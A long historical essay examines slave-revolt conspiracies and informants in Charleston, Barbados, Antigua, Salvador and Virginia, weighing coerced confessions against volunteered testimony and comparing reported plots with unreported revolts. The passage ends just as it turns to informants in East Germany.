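The court had executed the six men it considered ringleaders before learning much from them. Hamilton regretted that the workhouse had been too crowded to keep Vesey alone after his sentence, since solitary confinement might have made him talk. Poyas told the others to "die silent", and most did. By Johnson's count, 24 of the 35 hanged men said nothing in the court record.

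Officials meant the hangings to warn other slaves. On 26 July they hanged 22 men together at the edge of the city. Hamilton wrote in the preface to his account that a certain part of the population should learn that there was nothing "we are not powerful enough to punish". If a story that Paquette quotes is true, the hangings did not entirely have the effect he wanted. Moses Stuart, a New England scholar who visited that summer, recalled a magistrate telling him that black crowds had marched past singing and treated the condemned as martyrs. Stuart published this 28 years later, and it is hard to reconcile with the silence that Hamilton describes, though the two may have been describing different hangings.

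The second court met in August after the capture of William Garner, the last alleged ringleader still at large. It decided to hang only ringleaders, because "enough had been done for public example". It tried 14 men, hanged Garner, banished seven and acquitted six. Hamilton then declared the work finished. The table uses Lockley's figures for Camden and Hamilton's for Charleston. For Charleston, the last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

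| Outcome | Camden, 1816 | Charleston, 1822 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 17 | 131 |
| Hanged | 6 | 35 |
| Convicted and spared, or banished | 2 | 37 |
| Acquitted or released | 9 | 59 |

Compensation for executed slaves was low, so owners had a reason to want the arrests to stop. At Camden, one family, the Langs, owned three of the six hanged men. Owners also had a reason to prefer a trial to a lynching, because they needed a court's sentence to claim compensation. Lockley notes that the legislature had rejected claims for slaves killed by patrols or militia.

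This interest did little to slow the proceedings while whites were frightened. Bennett hired one of the city's best lawyers for his slaves and still lost three of them. Some owners helped the investigators. James Ferguson, a planter, had two men flogged in front of the others on his plantation but learned nothing for four weeks. Owners had more influence once the panic had eased. Hamilton says "private arrangements" with them to banish several slaves helped end the affair. He does not give the terms, but an owner could presumably sell a man he had sent abroad, and might get more than the state paid for a man it hanged.

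## Plots that courts enlarged or invented

In October 1692, four militia officers on Barbados found an enslaved man named Ben guilty of plotting a revolt, hung him up in chains and starved him almost to death. He then agreed to testify against others. He confirmed that enslaved people across the island had been about to rise, and that the officers had found out with exactly one day to spare. The officers called him "altogether the meanes of the farther discovery". They arrested and questioned between 200 and 300 people, and at least 114 died by hanging, burning or starvation. That is at least 38 percent of those arrested, compared with 27 percent in Charleston in 1822. By the end of the month, the assembly had passed its act promising freedom to informants.

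### Ben's confession

In a book extract published by Princeton Alumni Weekly, Jason Sharples describes how the officers recorded Ben's confession. They attached a table to their four-page report that arranged the plotters in regiments of horse and foot, just as the colony arranged its own militia. The table also gave the rebels posts in a future government, with a line joining each enslaved man's name to that of the gentleman he meant to replace. It listed Ben as governor. Sharples thinks Ben probably claimed the rank himself, because a more important prisoner had more to bargain with and could steer the arrests away from people he loved.

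The officers asked about the kind of rebellion they themselves would have organised, and a starving man agreed with them. Sharples argues that questioning led prisoners "down paths laid by European expectations".

This is a convincing argument that the table is useless as a guide to what anyone on Barbados intended. It's less convincing as evidence that nobody intended anything, because a man who really knew of a plan would also have described it in terms his judges understood. According to Smithsonian magazine, another historian, Jerome Handler, argues only that frightened officials overstated the threat on Barbados. It is hard to go further than he does on this evidence.

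### A plan that kept recurring

According to the court, Ben and the others planned to seize their masters' arms at night, gather at Bridgetown, set fires around the town and kill the sleepy men who came out. Sharples thinks this scenario was new in 1692 and mixed English and African ideas, and notes that it would become familiar in the eighteenth century. Courts and officials kept hearing versions of it for 130 years.

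| Date | Place | How the rising was supposed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1692 | Barbados | Seize arms at night, set fires around Bridgetown, kill the men who came out |
| 1736 | Antigua | Blow up a ball, then march on the capital from four directions |
| 1800 | Richmond | Set fire to the warehouses to draw whites away, then take the guns at the Capitol |
| 1816 | Camden | Set fire to one end of town, then take the arsenal |
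| 1822 | Charleston | Take the arsenals, set fires in several places, kill the whites as they came out |

The revolts that broke out in these years were less elaborate than the alleged plots. On Antigua in 1701, fifteen newly arrived slaves killed their owner, Samuel Martin, because he would not give them Christmas off. The rebels on St. John in 1733 killed the garrison, and those at Stono in 1739 took up arms in the countryside. The alleged plots resemble one another more than they resemble any of these revolts, as one would expect if magistrates brought the same idea of a revolt to each investigation.

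But people planning separately could have hit on the same idea, because whites kept their weapons in a few buildings and turned out at night for fires. Comparing plans with actual revolts is also a little unfair, because a revolt that goes wrong usually ends up smaller and less tidy than its plan. Gabriel's plot fits the pattern too, yet two volunteer informants described the march on Richmond before any arrests, and searchers found the swords. A familiar plan is a reason to check how a court got it, but it doesn't prove that the court made it up.

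### Antigua in 1736 and New York in 1741

The Antiguan authorities executed 88 people over the plot of 1736. They broke five on the wheel, hung six in irons until they died of hunger and thirst, and burned 77. The planters knew that the plan to blow them up at a ball closely resembled the Gunpowder Plot of 1605. David Barry Gaspar, the historian who has written about the case in most detail, accepts that the plot was real and that Prince Klaas helped to lead it.

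Some of the evidence does not come from confessions. Slaves gathered after midnight and summoned one another with conch shells. A constable who tried to break up a crowd reported that a man had cursed him and said his turn would come soon. The official report also claimed that Klaas's countrymen had treated him as a king for many years. This suggests that Klaas had a following and that people were angry. But testimony is the only evidence for the barrel of powder, the detail that turned a following into a massacre plot.

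Sharples found that the Antiguan prisoners could easily talk to one another in jail and work out what their captors wanted to hear. One of them, Langford's Billy, saved his life by giving evidence against at least fourteen suspects, and the court banished him instead of executing him. Four years later he was in a New York jail, heavily implicated in another alleged plot, which many researchers now regard as a product of hysteria. He told a fellow prisoner that he "understood these affairs very well" from Antigua, warned him that he would hang or burn unless he confessed and named two or three others, and suggested suitable people to accuse.

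His remark presumably reached the record through the other prisoner, who may have had his own reasons for repeating it, but it describes what Billy had already done once. It also suggests another reason alleged plots looked alike, since a witness who had learned how to satisfy one court could take the story to the next.

### Wade's and Johnson's doubts about Charleston

Of these cases, Charleston has by far the most detailed record and the most developed dispute. The historian Richard Wade first challenged the accepted story in 1964. Two of the accused, Bacchus Hammett and John Enslow, had made statements outside court that survived among planters' private papers. Wade found so many differences between these statements and the versions in the court's printed report that he concluded the report could not be trusted. He thought there had been no plot, or at most a vague plan "in the minds or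 on the tongues" of a few townsmen.

William Freehling, another historian, answered that Wade had never looked at the manuscript record of the trials. Freehling compared it with the printed report and said the judges had not falsified a single quotation. Johnson then compared the two word by word and found thousands of changes. Most were small, but together they made the testimony clearer and more damning. The report left out the not-guilty pleas that 45 men had entered in July but included the two guilty pleas. Where Joe LaRoche had spoken of "the Legislature" freeing the slaves, the judges printed "Congress", which directed the blame at antislavery politicians in the North.

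Johnson came to the subject while reviewing three new books on Vesey. One was Edward Pearson's modern edition of the trial manuscripts, which differs from the earlier manuscript in at least 5,000 places. For example, one witness had said that a prisoner "never said positively" that he would join, but in the edition the prisoner does say so positively. Wade and Johnson were therefore right about the printed sources, and Freehling's defence of the judges does not hold up on that point.

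Johnson then argued that the manuscript testimony is also unreliable. Every June witness who gave a time for the rising said Sunday night, and none gave the date. In July, after the whole city had seen the militia turn out, witnesses routinely said 16 June. Monday Gell's testimony also changed. On 13 July he testified that he had never kept a list or written to Haiti. Later that month he said he had kept a list of about 40 names, and that Vesey, by then dead, had written to Haiti's president. Enslow had meanwhile testified that Gell was writing the letter.

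Johnson uses a Vermont case from 1819 to show that such pressure can produce a detailed false confession. Neighbours urged two white brothers, Jesse and Stephen Boorn, to confess to killing their brother-in-law. Jesse said that Stephen had done it, and Stephen finally wrote a confession describing how he had buried the body, dug it up and thrown most of the charred bones in the river. The jury convicted them. Their lawyer then found the supposed victim alive, working on a farm in New Jersey. If free men could give false confessions under this pressure, enslaved men in a workhouse could too.

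### Talk or a plot

Johnson thinks the Charleston witnesses were mostly repeating rumours that had begun with the newspapers. In December 1821 the *Charleston Courier* reported that "on the subject of Emancipation an act will probably pass". The bill concerned a few owners who wanted to free particular slaves, but the paper did not make that clear and never explained that nothing came of the bill. A literate black Charlestonian could have concluded that the state had freed the slaves and that local whites were hiding it, and according to Rolla Bennett, Vesey said almost exactly that.

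Gell's harness shop was a place to hear the news, and witnesses named 57 men who had discussed a rising with him. They included more than three-quarters of the men the city hanged. Caesar Smith admitted in court that he had often talked about a rising but denied joining anything, and the court hanged him. Johnson concludes that the judges mistook angry talk for a plan.

He also finds the organisation of the alleged plan absurd. Gell said Hammett was going to bring 500 muskets, while Hammett said he had brought a pistol and a sword. Seven men passed round a pistol at a meeting, and only one could make it fire. Vesey supposedly gave Jesse Blackwood two dollars to hire a horse, ride 22 miles to a plantation he had never seen, and summon the men of the countryside. Blackwood stayed in town and told Vesey that a patrol had turned him back. Vesey did not leave the city either, although he was free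 to go during the 23 days between the first arrest and his own.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because the judges reported that officials searched for Vesey for three days and found him hiding in the house of one of his wives. The others are harder to dismiss. Governor Bennett also stressed the Blackwood story, writing that one could hardly imagine a plot "more crude or imperfect". He took it as a sign of a bad plan, while Johnson takes it as a sign that there was no plan. Many real plots have been badly organised, so this evidence alone cannot show which of them is right.

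Johnson's evidence rules out using the July testimony to judge the extent of the plot. A man's conviction in July shows little more than that Gell, Drayton or Strohecker had named him. But Wilson told his owner about the planned rising, including its date, on 14 June, before the militia had turned out, so the July questioning can't have produced his account.

### Evidence from outside the court

Paquette objects that Johnson did not look beyond the court record. White ministers visited the prisoners, and one of them, Benjamin Palmer, who knew many black Charlestonians, heard Rolla Bennett confess his "sin" as a leader of the plot. Mary Lamboll Beach, a friend of Palmer's, wrote that Vesey had tried to persuade Bennett and other churchgoers to join because whites had restricted their worship. The city also arrested a man whom Palmer's family owned and Palmer had helped raise. Palmer was stunned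 at first but became "fully convinced" of the man's guilt. Paquette knows of no minister who doubted the court's main findings.

These letters are private, and Beach had no verdicts to defend. But the ministers were mostly hearing from men whom the court had already questioned or condemned, and at least one minister passed a confession back to the court. The letters are therefore independent of the judges, but less so of the workhouse. Bennett's confession to Palmer has some weight because he admitted his guilt and because it agrees with what Wilson and LaRoche had said before his arrest.

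Other evidence is weaker. The abolitionist Thomas Wentworth Higginson reported in 1861 that a free man who had worked in Vesey's shop generally confirmed the official story, but the report is secondhand and gives no details. According to a letter of August 1822, the planter Elias Horry asked his favourite coachman whether he was guilty, and the coachman said that he was and that he had meant to kill Horry. Horry did not write the letter, and stories of this kind spread easily in a frightened city.

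Paquette also relies on Moses Stuart, the visiting scholar who heard that black crowds had sung for the condemned. The magistrate in Stuart's story added that all the best servants in the city were coming forward to accuse themselves, "even those who were as innocent of it as the child unborn". If the magistrate said this, it suggests strong support for the plot, but also means officials knew some confessions were false.

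Paquette's strongest point is that the court's two leading critics believed in some kind of plot. The court had hanged three valuable slaves owned by Governor Bennett, and Justice William Johnson had publicly quarrelled with the judges. Both men would have gained by showing that the plot was imaginary, but they argued only that the city had exaggerated it.

Paquette compares the Vesey case with Cuba, where officials used so much torture in 1844 that people remember it as the Year of the Lash. Generations of Cuban historians dismissed both the court records and the plot. Papers in archives outside Cuba have since persuaded Paquette that several overlapping plots existed, though officials filled in many of the details. A brutal investigation can therefore start from a real plot. Paquette also argues that false news of freedom has set off many slave revolts, so if Vesey misread the *Courier*,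 the mistake may explain why he began to plan one.

Douglas Egerton defends the testimony more directly in his biography of Vesey, another of the books Johnson reviewed. He writes that evidence from frightened or tortured prisoners "is not by definition spurious; it is merely coerced". This is true, but historians still need other evidence to show which parts are accurate. Egerton and Paquette have separately and together published at least three essays answering Johnson with new evidence. They have made it hard to believe that nothing was going on in Charleston, but they have not shown that thousands of people were involved.

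### Spady on the volunteers and the manuscript

In 2011 Spady examined the evidence that remained without the jailhouse testimony. Johnson had proposed that a statement against a witness's own interest is more likely to be true. LaRoche, who volunteered his testimony, made such a statement when he admitted that he might have followed the rebels. Spady adds that the governor's lawyer was defending Rolla Bennett and could have attacked Wilson's evidence, but seems not to have tried. If the court had invented Wilson's or LaRoche's words, the governor would surely have said so. LaRoche's admission also makes it unlikely that he and Wilson had agreed on a story.

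Spady's argument is the best one for a real plot, and it is deliberately narrow. It establishes that Rolla Bennett was trying to recruit people for a rising. Wilson told the court that Bennett had never said "in express words" that he would join one, though the two men seemed to understand each other. LaRoche's testimony was more explicit. Spady leaves out LaRoche's later statement that Vesey had also spoken to him, as well as the confession in which Bennett named Vesey, because both came under the kind of questioning that Johnson distrusts. So the most reliable evidence establishes nothing certain about Vesey. Benjamin Ford, a white boy of 15 or 16 who worked near Vesey's house, testified that Vesey complained constantly about how Black people were treated and said that all men had equal rights, which shows Vesey's views but not his plans.

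The volunteers' testimony doesn't settle the size of the plot either. Both said that 4,000 men would come from James Island alone. Other witnesses mentioned a list of 9,000 names, 6,600 recruits in the country, or 500 men. One witness could say only that a certain recruiter had engaged "2 or 3". Even the court called the numbers "altogether conjectural". Spady thinks the recruiters exaggerated on purpose, because humble people would join only if they expected to win. If he is right, Wilson and LaRoche honestly repeated numbers that a recruiter had inflated.

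Spady's *Take Freedom* (2026) reexamines the manuscripts. Joel Criswell's review in Civil War Monitor reports that Spady identified the copyist from his handwriting as Christopher Jeannerett, a clerk whom Governor Bennett had hired. Spady told Charleston City Paper that Jeannerett had taken no part in the trials and had copied the two lead judges' notes, which are now lost. This makes forgery unlikely, because Bennett was the court's fiercest official critic and a clerk working for him had no reason to improve the judges' case.

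It also weakens one of Johnson's arguments. He had dated most of the earlier manuscript to the weeks of the trials, so he treated its lack of any June trial or verdict as significant. If those pages are a clerk's copy of rough notes, the judges may not have written the verdicts down. But Johnson's main complaint was about how the judges obtained these words, and a faithful copy proves only that they recorded them.

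Spady also argues that Vesey was one leader among several. The witnesses disagreed about who was in charge, naming Vesey, Gullah Jack, Gell, one of the governor's slaves and an unknown white man. Johnson takes this as a sign that they were inventing, while Spady thinks it is what one would expect from a movement without a single head, in which each recruit knew the person who had approached him. He suggests that the court picked out Vesey because it already disliked him as an outspoken free black man. Spady's reading fits the early reports better, but contradictory testimony is weak evidence for any particular leadership structure.

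The two historians also disagree about the prisoners who said nothing. Johnson sees innocent men who refused to save themselves by accusing others, while Spady sees a community that protected its members by keeping quiet and told the judges selected truths that suited the judges' prejudices. If Spady is right, the record is misleading even where the copyist was accurate, because the witnesses were also trying to influence the judges.

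A group of men in Charleston was probably recruiting for a rising in the spring of 1822, and the court probably made the plot out to be much larger than it was. No one knows how many men they had recruited or whether they could have acted on the planned night.

### What masters could learn from a confession

The Charleston judges did try to test the testimony. They were impressed when witnesses agreed with each other, even though Gell and Drayton had shared a cell and probably heard each other testify. When searchers found no guns, the judges wrote that to conclude there had been none would contradict all the other evidence. When nobody rose on 16 June, they credited the militia, and by then hardly anything could have persuaded them that they were wrong.

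A confession is useful evidence only if a guilty prisoner is more likely to make it than an innocent one. Suppose a condemned man will confirm a plot 90 percent of the time if it is real and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. His confession multiplies the odds that the plot is real by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. A magistrate who started at 50 percent, which is high if real plots were rare, should move to only 53 percent. Ten such confessions would bring him to 76 percent if the prisoners had not influenced one another. If they had all repeated one story from a shared cell, he should still be at about 53 percent.

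An unprompted report is far better evidence. If people are ten times as likely to bring a report when there is a plot as when there isn't, one report raises the magistrate's confidence that there is a plot from 50 percent to 91. All these numbers are invented, and the ten-to-one ratio depends on why the person came forward. It falls if officials have offered a reward, as on Barbados, or if an owner has demanded to know what his slave has heard. A report made in the hope of payment could look just like one made out of fear or conscience, and officials who had already offered money or threatened death had made it harder to know which they were hearing.

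Justice Johnson's newspaper article of June 1822 described how a false alarm could lead to an execution. During a scare near the Georgia border in about 1810, a bored and half-drunk army trumpeter blew his horn, and cavalrymen nearby took it for the rebels' signal. They seized the only black man they could find, whipped him, blindfolded him and sharpened a sabre beside him. He then said that another slave, called Billy, owned a horn. Searchers found Billy asleep among his family and the horn in a corner, full of cobwebs, but the court still hanged him.

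## How plotters guarded against informants, and revolts that no one betrayed

People who really were planning a revolt knew that whites depended on informants, so they tried to limit who heard of the plan and how much each person knew. But an uprising needed large numbers, and people on scattered plantations had to know when to start, so these limits made a revolt harder to organize.

### Choosing whom to tell

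Recruiters in Charleston turned to friends and relatives, while those in Salvador, the capital of the Brazilian province of Bahia, relied on shared African origin. Porters in Salvador waited for customers at fixed spots called *cantos*. Each canto had its own captain and belonged to people of one origin, such as the Yoruba speakers whom Brazilians called Nagôs, according to *Slave Resistance in Brazil* (Reis, 1988). African Muslims used the waiting time to teach Arabic and sew ritual garments. Organisers could therefore recruit from groups that already had a leader, a common language and a reason to sit together. In 1814 slaveholders complained that Africans gathered in the streets at night, spoke freely in their own languages and signalled with whistles and passwords.

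Recruiting this way made a plot harder for outsiders to follow but narrowed its support. The Africans who revolted in Salvador in 1835 said they would kill creoles (black people born in Brazil) as well as whites. Bahia's rulers used creole and mulatto troops to control slaves. The Count of Arcos, the governor in 1814, called the divisions among Africans the strongest guarantee of peace in Brazil's large cities.

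Shared origin did not prevent leaks, either. Guilhermina Rosa de Souza, who exposed the plot of 1835, was a Nagô like most of the rebels. Her husband had heard the news from sailors in the port, and her friend Sabina da Cruz, whose husband belonged to the movement, knew of a house where some of the rebels met. The Barbados plotters of 1675 had tried to prevent leaks through their wives by telling them nothing, but a young man from their own people gave the plan away.

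Some recruiters were also wary of servants who were close to their masters. A man whom Peter Poyas approached in Charleston testified that Poyas warned him not to mention the plan to "those waiting men who receive presents of old coats" from their masters, because they would betray it. Waiting men were personal servants, who had favours to lose and could speak to a master alone. Poyas added that he would speak to them himself, so he was leaving their recruitment to an experienced organiser rather than excluding them.

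The planners could hardly have done without trusted servants. The governor's man Rolla Bennett was one of their recruiters. The magazine Tempest describes another servant, Frank, who sometimes drove his owner's son between Charleston and a plantation more than 30 miles away. A field hand could rarely make that journey without arousing suspicion. The same servants were best placed both to spread the plot and to betray it. William Paul ignored Poyas's advice altogether when he spoke to the cook Peter Prioleau, whom he hardly knew.

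### Telling each recruit little

A recruiter could protect himself by starting vaguely. Charles Drayton asked Patrick to join him, and Patrick had to ask what he would be joining. When Poyas approached Yorrick in a similar way, Yorrick asked whether he meant the church. Anyone who walked away at that point had almost nothing to report. But in the testimony that the College of Charleston reproduces, Poyas gave up this protection as soon as Yorrick asked, telling him that black people were going to take the country from the whites.

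Plotters also held back details from people they were unsure of. Pharo, another enslaved man, testified that Monday Gell had been about to tell him "something particular" when Drayton winked and Gell stopped. Drayton later asked Pharo to lend him a horse for the evening of Sunday 16 June, apparently without saying why.

Plotters gained the most by withholding the date, since most of the known reports in Virginia came on or around the chosen day. Recruits who learned it only at the last moment would have less time to find a white person who would listen. But plotters then had to reach everyone at once. In 1816 rebels on Barbados used burning sugar cane as a signal, which could cross several parishes in minutes without a messenger. But once someone had lit the cane too early, nobody could take the signal back.

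### Oaths, threats and silence

Plotters used oaths to make telling frightening or shameful in itself. On Antigua in 1736, the judges reported that recruits had sworn by drinking rum mixed with earth from graves, which made the dead witnesses. This detail came from people under interrogation, but it fits that purpose. Gabriel's recruiters swore nobody to secrecy. An oath might have kept some of their men quiet, but it would not have bound people who refused to join or merely overheard. Anna on Barbados, Prioleau and Wilson in Charleston, and Guilhermina in Salvador all seem to have been outside the plots they reported, so there is no reason to think any of them had sworn an oath.

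Some rebels used threats or violence against people outside the plot. Before the Barbados revolt of 1816, a messenger named John told the people on one plantation that the leaders would burn their houses if they did not help set fire to the estate, according to confessions that Beckles (1985) uses in *The Slave-Drivers' War*. Reis reports that in Salvador in April 1830, about twenty rebels broke into a slave market, recruited more than 100 newly arrived Yorubas, and killed 18 others who refused to join.

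Fear could keep people quiet without making them fight well. Beckles thinks the skilled slaves who led the Barbados revolt threatened field hands because they had failed to win them over, and that this partly explains the weak support the rebels received. A threat could also push someone to seek protection from whites.

Spady emphasises that black Charlestonians kept secrets without needing to be threatened. According to Civil War Monitor's summary of his argument, they had developed an "ethos of silence" to protect runaways and one another from owners who could sell or punish them at will. People who had long kept quiet about a neighbour's hiding place would also keep quiet about a plot, even if they wanted no part in it. This explains why recruiters could approach men like Patrick and Pompey for months without any white person hearing of it. After the arrests, the leaders turned to what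 Spady, quoted by Broomall, calls "silence, deception, and tactically incomplete truth-telling". The habit of silence was strong but not universal, and a single informant was enough to expose a plot.

On Barbados in 1675, a man chained beside Tony called for water, which the pamphlet that Brewer and Gemmell introduce describes as customary before a confession. Tony understood that the man was about to confess and asked whether he meant to kill all their countrymen. His rebuke protected people whom the officials had not yet identified. When the spectators jeered that they would soon see Tony burn, he answered that if they roasted him today, they could not roast him tomorrow. The pamphleteer explains that these men believed they would return to their own country after death.

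That belief weakened the main threat officials could make. The official at the stake also had little to bargain with, since he was asking a man already chained to it to confess and apparently offered him nothing in return. It was easier to stay silent when talking brought no benefit. In Charleston, Gell and Drayton also had friendships and convictions, but they talked when they thought it might save their lives.

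### Isaac's remark and the plots nobody tried

Isaac, whom the Camden court hanged in July 1816, told the town council that others had mentioned an uprising to him. He said he had liked the scheme but thought black people so deceitful "that it would not do". Lockley, who quotes the council's record, adds that Scipio's report proved Isaac right.

Isaac was under arrest and had a strong reason to present himself as a doubter. He also gave evidence against three other prisoners, which supported his argument. If the court was right that he had joined the plot, his doubts had not kept him out of it. Still, the argument was a natural one for an enslaved man to make, and he presumably expected the council to find it believable.

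Mistrust of this kind could prevent a revolt that no one had betrayed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a man will join a rising only if he thinks it has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, and that he gives it a 30 percent chance if it stays secret and none if it is betrayed. He will join if he thinks the chance of secrecy is at least one third. If news of a betrayal in the next district lowers that estimate to one quarter, the chance of winning falls to 7.5 percent and he stays out. His absence weakens the rising, which makes the next man less willing to join. One informant could therefore discourage people who had never met him.

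Plotters seem to have understood the problem, which would explain why Charleston recruiters claimed thousands of members, as Spady suggests. The Charleston judges wanted to deepen the mistrust.

Nobody can count the plots that mistrust prevented, because people who discussed a revolt and decided against it usually left no record. Barbados may be an example of mistrust preventing plots. Informants and coerced witnesses had helped the authorities kill many people there in 1675 and 1692, and after a minor affair in 1701 whites recorded no further attempt until 1816. But the island was also flat, with few places to hide, and had an unusually large white population for the Caribbean. Planters credited their own mild treatment of enslaved people. The evidence does not show how much fear of informants contributed.

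### Barbados in 1816 and Virginia in 1831

Beckles finds that nobody in the slave community deliberately betrayed the Barbados revolt of 1816, which makes it a good test of how much slaveholders' safety depended on informants. Organisers on several plantations planned it for months and held their last meeting on Good Friday, under cover of a dance. Whites had noticed more "insolence" but expected nothing worse. Robert Haynes, a planter and assemblyman, wrote that he had slept with his bedroom door open on the night the revolt began.

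The rising started at about half past eight on Easter Sunday, 14 April. The governor said it was three days early because one of the rebels was drunk. Word did not reach the garrison near Bridgetown, fifteen miles away, until about two in the morning. The local militia set out at dawn and the regular troops at about ten. By then fires were burning across several parishes.

Beckles estimates that about 3,900 enslaved men fought, which he treats as an upper limit, though his own percentages give closer to 3,600. The rebels faced about 4,000 militiamen and soldiers with far better weapons. At noon on Monday, at Lowthers plantation, a militia detachment met rebels who outnumbered it four to one. Several rebels had muskets, but most carried swords, pitchforks and other farm tools, and they scattered when the militia fired. The next morning, 150 black soldiers of the 1st West India Regiment defeated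 about 400 rebels at Bayleys plantation, killing 40 and capturing 70. Some rebels had apparently mistaken the soldiers for reinforcements from Haiti. The fighting was over by Wednesday.

One white militiaman and two of the black soldiers died in the fighting. By late September the governor counted 144 executions and thought about 50 rebels had died in the fighting, while an anonymous writer put total deaths among the enslaved at nearly 1,000. The rebels had burned a quarter of the year's sugar cane. Surprise had helped them do a great deal of damage to property, but they killed few white people. The plan itself may be one reason, since Colonel John Best, who commanded the militia at Lowthers, believed the rebels meant to burn the estates first and kill white men on the following days. The early start also left other parishes unprepared, which the governor thought had kept the revolt smaller.

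Nat Turner's revolt in Southampton County, Virginia, went differently. Turner, an enslaved preacher, told four men about his plan in February 1831, according to the confession that the lawyer Thomas Gray published that year. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a 0.1 percent chance per month that each person tells, four people would have about a 98 percent chance of keeping a secret for six months. Two more men joined them at a last meeting on 21 August, and the seven began killing before dawn the next morning. They gathered recruits as they moved from farm to farm, and these recruits had no time to report anything.

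Perhaps 60 or 70 people rode with Turner at the height of the revolt. They killed about 55 white men, women and children, far more than the much larger rebel force on Barbados killed. Militia broke up the main group that afternoon, and the revolt was over within about two days. White men then killed dozens of black people without trial, including many who had taken no part, and the state hanged about 20 people, including Turner, who had hidden for two months. Keeping his circle small gave Turner complete surprise, but he could not know how many people would join him, and far too few did.

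### Salvador in 1835

The authorities in Salvador had only a few hours' warning of the Malê revolt, named after the term for Yoruba Muslims. According to the reference article *Malê Rebellion*, its leaders had chosen five in the morning on Sunday 25 January, when Africans normally had a reason to be in the streets because they were fetching water. The leaders also planned to light fires around the city to distract the authorities, according to Impressões Rebeldes' *Revolta dos Malês* (2026).

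Guilhermina told a white neighbour on the Saturday night, and the president of the province called out the police. A patrol checking suspect addresses came to a house on Ladeira da Praça and tried to force the door. In *The Malê Revolt*, Reis describes nearly sixty men rushing out with swords and knives. According to Not Even Past's *Slave Rebellion in Brazil*, the fighting began shortly after one in the morning, about four hours before the rebels had intended.

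They went first to the city hall, where the authorities were holding the respected Muslim leader Pacífico Licutan over his owner's debts. Guards fired on them from two sides, and they failed to free him. They marched through the streets shouting for others to join, attacked two police stations, and then headed for the sugar district, where many slaves were expecting them. Cavalry stopped them at Água de Meninos, a beach on the way out of the city, and killed many of them there. Four years earlier, a provincial president had refused an order to disband this cavalry, arguing that the province needed it against slaves.

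Close to 600 men took part, in a city of about 65,500 people. Reis puts the dead at more than seventy rebels and some ten of their opponents or bystanders. *When Brazil's African Muslims scared the world* (Africa Is Country, 2025) reports that the police chief estimated only 50 dead rebels at the time. Reis's later count is probably better, since some rebels drowned or died of wounds after the police made their estimate.

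The revolt went ahead despite the warning, but the rebels had to start in the dark with only part of their number, before the planned fires and before most of the city's slaves were awake. No one can say how many more would have joined at five, but the leaders had spent months preparing for a rising at that hour.

### What a warning was worth to slaveholders

The table compares plots that informants reported with revolts that began with little or no warning. The figures for Jamaica come from *Anticipating Freedom* (Williams 2022), and the others come from the accounts above and in earlier sections. The last column includes both people killed in the fighting and those executed.

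| Date and place | Warning from informants | People who rose | Deaths among whites and troops | Deaths among rebels and suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, Richmond | Hours | None | None | 27 |
| 1807, Salvador | Before the chosen day | None | None | 2 |
| 1816, Camden | Two weeks | None | None | 6 |
| 1822, Charleston | 17 days | None | None | 35 |
| 1835, Salvador | A few hours | About 600 | About 10, including bystanders | More than 70 |
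| 1816, Barbados | None | Up to 3,900 | 3 | About 200 to 1,000 |
| 1831, Virginia | None | 60 to 70 | About 55 | About 20 hanged, dozens killed without trial |
| 1831, Jamaica | Rumours | Over 20,000 | 14 whites | More than 500 |

On this evidence, informants gave slaveholders earlier warning and probably saved some of their lives. No white person died in the four plots that informants exposed before anyone rose. Informants cannot take all the credit for that, because some of those plots were smaller than the courts claimed and might have come to nothing. The number of white deaths also depended on what the rebels set out to do. A warning would have mattered most in Southampton County, where a few men went from house to house at night, and less on Barbados, where rebels mostly burned cane.

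Informants also protected property. The 1816 revolt cost Barbados an estimated £175,000, and the 1831 revolt cost Jamaica more than £1.1 million. Rewarding an informant with $1,100 and a small pension looks cheap by comparison.

Fewer black people also usually died when a plot was reported than when a revolt broke out. After a plot was reported in Bahia in 1807, the authorities shot two men and gave eleven others 150 lashes each. When slave fishermen near Salvador rose in 1814, about 50 rebels died in the fighting and the authorities hanged four more. This gives some support to Spady's view that Prioleau could have informed to protect his community, but only if the plot was real and would have gone ahead. At least 114 people died on Barbados in 1692 over a plot whose extent nobody can establish. An informant's report could lead to deaths like these as easily as it could prevent a massacre.

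Unreported revolts usually failed anyway, because slaveholders still had muskets and horses and the government could send more. Williams writes that the rebels of Demerara, a British colony in South America, took their masters completely by surprise in 1823, though other histories record that a servant warned his owner that morning. Local militia soon put the revolt down. Suppressing a revolt in Jamaica took two weeks. Reis lists slave revolts or conspiracies in Bahia in twelve different years between 1807 and 1835, none of which overthrew slavery there. After one in 1828, the provincial president planned to station more than 700 armed men in the sugar district. He accepted that troops could not stop slaves from rising and said they were meant to prevent a general revolt.

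### Saint-Domingue in 1791

The main exception was Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. It had nearly half a million enslaved people and about 30,000 whites, a ratio of roughly fifteen to one. On Barbados in 1816 the ratio was less than five to one. The revolt began on the northern plain in August 1791, and within weeks tens of thousands had joined it, burned hundreds of plantations and killed hundreds of whites. After twelve years of fighting, the rebels defeated Napoleon's army and created the first black republic in the western world.

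Numbers alone do not explain the victory, since whites were also badly outnumbered on Antigua and in Jamaica. The French Revolution had split the colony's whites into hostile factions, free people of colour were fighting for political rights, and Spain and Britain later invaded. In 1793 French officials in the colony began freeing slaves, partly to win them over as soldiers. Division among rulers did not always help rebels. When Brazilians and Portuguese fought over Bahia in 1822 and 1823, slaves rose only on a small scale, which Reis suggests was partly because whites had never been so well armed.

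The rebels of Saint-Domingue did not keep their secret either. About a week before the rising, some of them set a fire too early. Whites caught and questioned several people, who described the plan and named leaders. Some plantation managers refused to believe that their own trusted men were involved, and the authorities made too few arrests to stop the rising.

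## Whether modern police states still need informants

Slaveholders had no wiretaps, cameras or databases, so their reliance on informants does not show whether a government with such equipment would still need them. East Germany in the 1980s and China since the early 2000s are better tests because both governments had informants and technical surveillance at the same time. If technology replaces informants, a government should use fewer of them as its equipment improves. If the two are complements, the equipment should help officials decide whom to watch, and informants should remain useful.

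Neither East Germany nor China was a slave society, and officials mostly shared a language with the people they watched. Many citizens supported the government or depended on it for a job, so officials could ask many people to inform. The police also kept permanent files, whereas a slaveholder's inquiry usually began only after somebody had talked. And they wanted to hear about much more than planned revolts. The East German police considered a private complaint about the government worth recording even if no plot existed, and the person who made it was more likely to lose a promotion than to be executed.

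### East Germany's unofficial collaborators

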